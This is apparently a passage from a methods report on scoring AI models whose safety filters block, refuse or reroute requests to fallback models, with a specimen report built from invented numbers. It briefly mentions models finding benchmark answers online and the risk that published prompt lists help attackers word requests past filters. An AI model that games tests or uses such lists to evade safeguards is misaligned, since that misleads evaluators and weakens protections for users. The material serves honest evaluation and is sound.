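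If a provider doesn't publish a version number for its filter, an evaluator can still roughly identify the filter. On the day of the test, the evaluator sends a fixed, private set of harmless questions that come close to sensitive subjects, and records how many the filter blocks. A later team that sends the same set and gets a very different count is probably testing a different filter.

To estimate the detection rule's errors, reviewers should read a random sample of the replies it flagged as refusals and another of the replies it didn't flag. The first sample shows how often the rule mistakes an answer for a refusal, and the second shows how often it misses a refusal. Finding no errors in a small sample is only weak evidence that the rule is accurate. After $n$ error-free checks, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$, so with 50 checks the true rate could still be about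 6%.

Item-level records should contain each question's identifier, topic, and outcome, whether the answer was right, and which model wrote it. Anyone could then compute a common-items score for any two models, which they can't do from the published totals for Fable 5 and GPT-5 on MedQA.

### Exclusions that are defensible

An evaluation should leave some items out of the score. Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark consists of assignments that a law firm partner might give a junior lawyer. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 1,235 of the benchmark's 1,251 problems and excluded the other 16 because their data were defective. Anthropic had identified those 16 before testing, so Fable 5.1's replies couldn't have influenced the choice.

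Excluding the 16 problems also made little difference to the score. Fable 5.1 met every criterion on 19.09% of the problems that remained. With the excluded problems counted, the figure would have been between 18.8%, if it had failed them all, and 20.1%, if it had passed them all. An evaluator can publish a range like this in one line.

A useful test for excluding an item is whether the evaluator would have removed it no matter how the model replied. The 16 legal problems pass because the missing documents would be missing whatever the model wrote, but a virology question blocked by a filter does not, since the evaluator would have kept it if the filter had let it through.

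| Reason for removing an item | Removed whatever the model replied? | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect found before the run | Yes | Remove it for every model |
| Defect found after the run | Yes, if reviewers checked all items | Fix or remove it for every model and score again |
| Request that reviewers judged too dangerous before the run | Yes | Move it to a safety test |
| Refusal, block or fallback | No | Keep it in the total |
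| Answer found by cheating | No | Mark it wrong |
| Question needing an image the model can't read | No | Keep it in the total |

Evaluators sometimes follow the last two rules already. In its September tests on Humanity's Last Exam with web search, Anthropic had Opus 5 look for runs that appeared to have found the answers online, and marked confirmed cases wrong instead of dropping them. Artificial Analysis grades models that can't read images on all 1,000 questions of a newer version of that exam, although 272 of them include an image.

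Evaluators should be more cautious about defects found after a run. If they look for faulty questions only among those their own model failed, they will probably find some, and removing them can only raise that model's score. Reviewers should check every item, or a random sample, without seeing which ones the model got right.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) shows a sound way to correct a benchmark after publication. It uses a private set of 120 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could satisfy and replaced a document that didn't match its task. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass. Vals AI then reran every model from scratch, gave the benchmark a new version number, and warned readers not to compare the new results with the old ones.

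Even a neutral exclusion can change what a score measures. In September, Anthropic dropped 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks because the original program, which the AI has to rebuild, scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. No AI model's behaviour affected that choice, so it doesn't favour cautious models over permissive ones. But the score now covers only the 83% of tasks with more reliable tests, and programs that are hard to test may also be hard to rebuild.

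### A specimen report

The specimen below uses the version of the 100-item example with a filter and a fallback model. All its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question, fixed on October 1 | How many fewer correct answers will customers get from the safer service than from the original model? |
| Main quantity and margin | As-delivered cost; a loss of up to 8 points counts as small |
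| Items | 103 written; 3 removed on October 2 for wrong answer keys; 100 given to both models |
| Safer service | Safety-trained model, input filter version 4, automatic fallback to an older model |
| Run | October 6; evaluator's own harness, version 1.2; one run per item; no retry after a block |
| Detection rule | The API's stop reason, plus its record of which model replied |
| Detection errors | Two reviewers read all 200 replies and found no missed refusals and no false alarms |
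| Records released | Outcomes for all 100 items; full text for the 80 ordinary ones only |

The flow count follows every item to its outcome.

| Outcome | Original model | Safer service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items sent | 100 | 100 |
| Answered by the model under test | 100 | 80 |
| Refused by the model | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked, with no answer | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked and rerouted | 0 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 0 (2 lost replies recovered on rerun) | 0 |
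| Correct answers from the model under test | 80 | 68 |
| Correct answers from the fallback model | 0 | 4 |

The scores come next, starting with the main quantity. The intervals are based on comparing the two models item by item, assuming that the original model correctly answered every sensitive item that the fallback model or the unfiltered model got right.

| Score | Original model | Safer service | Cost in points (95% interval) |
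| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As-delivered | 80% | 72% | 8 (1.4 to 14.6) |
| Refusal-as-failure | 80% | 68% | 12 (4.5 to 19.5) |
| Common items, covering 80 of 100 | 90% | 85% | 5 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Safeguards-off, run by the developer | 80% | 74% | 6 (−0.1 to 12.1) |
| Worst-case bounds if the safer model had answered everything | 80% | 68% to 88% | −8 to 12 |

A final table gives the results by topic.

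| Topic | Items | Blocked | Original model | Safer service, as-delivered | Safer service, refusal-as-failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80 | 0% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Sensitive | 20 | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The evaluator could summarise the results by saying that customers got 80 correct answers from the original model and 72 from the safer service, including 4 from the fallback model. The summary could also include the fact that the filter blocked every sensitive item.

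The evaluator can't claim that the loss is small, because the measured cost equals the 8-point margin and its interval extends to 14.6 points. The 85% answered-only score appears in the row for common items, alongside the original model's 90% on the same questions, so readers won't mistake it for a gain.

The specimen includes the worst-case bounds because an outsider can calculate them without trusting anyone. It also includes the developer's safeguards-off result of 74%, which is more precise but depends on the developer having switched off the right filter and nothing else.

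### Cost, secrecy and changing filters

Most of these scores come from a single run, provided that fallback is on and the log records which model wrote each reply, so reporting them should be feasible for smaller teams too. Inspect, the open-source harness maintained by the UK government institute UK AISI, already makes this fairly easy. According to UK AISI, one setting turns on fallback, and the log records the policy area when every model declines.

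Some harnesses make it harder to tell which model did the work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs for that event.

A safeguards-off run adds to the cost of an evaluation, for teams that have access to one. Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting cost Artificial Analysis an average of $3.76 per task. At that price, repeating 100 tasks would cost $376, and repeating only the 20 that the filter blocked would cost about $75. Paying people to check the detection rule may well cost more than the computing. A team that can't afford the extra run can publish the bounds instead, since calculating them takes only arithmetic.

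Security is a more serious concern, because a list of blocked and accepted prompts could help an attacker find wording that gets past a filter. Attackers can already get some of this information by testing prompts, since Anthropic's API returns the policy area of most blocked requests, so a published refusal rate for "virology" adds very little. But the text of dangerous items that got through could save an attacker a lot of work. Evaluators should withhold that text, merge topics that contain only a few items, and offer the full records to vetted researchers. The drawback is that outsiders can't check some of the most important items.

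Filters also change after publication. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls any score taken with filters on "a moving target" because Anthropic can retune the filters at any time. The fallback can change too. At launch, Fable 5 sent blocked biology questions to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic names the newer Opus 5 as the fallback in its August account of the updated biology filter. An as-delivered biology score from June was therefore out of date by September, even if Fable 5 hadn't changed.

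Dating each score partly addresses the problem that updates can change how many questions are blocked. Rerunning the whole benchmark after every update would be wasteful, so an evaluator could send the same small set of harmless test questions each month and rerun the benchmark only when the share blocked changes by more than a preset limit.

### One headline number, and fairness to cautious developers

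Many readers want a single number, and leaderboards need one to sort by. The standard allows this if the evaluator chooses the number before the run and prints its name beside it. For the specimen, the entry could read "72% as delivered (68% by the model itself, 20% rerouted)". That takes about as much room as the "Default Fallback" label and also shows the share rerouted. tairc warns that a composite score can hide a small number of severe failures, so the report should still show any topic with a very high refusal rate, even if it barely affects the average.

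The hardest objection to scoring refusals as failures is that doing so penalises developers for being careful. tairc points out that a high-risk institution may reasonably accept more mistaken refusals to prevent a few disasters. It also cites OR-Bench, a test of 25 models in which those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones (correlation 0.878). If caution usually reduces usefulness, a table that shows only the lost usefulness will make the safest models look worst.

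Sorting the items beforehand partly addresses this, because a model then loses no points for declining requests it should decline. The capability table should also appear next to the results of a separate safety test. Suppose two filters each stop every dangerous request in that test, but one also blocks 5 of 100 legitimate questions and the other blocks 20. If both models are equally accurate on the questions they answer, their scores could be identical when refusals are left out, giving the developer of the more precise filter no credit. Scores that count refusals as failures would show the difference.

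The objection still has some force, because if customers look only at the capability column, a developer can move up the ranking by loosening its filter. A reporting standard doesn't prevent this. Leaderboards could reduce the incentive by ranking only models that meet a minimum standard on the safety test, but developers who sell to hospitals, schools or security firms would have good reasons to want different minimums.
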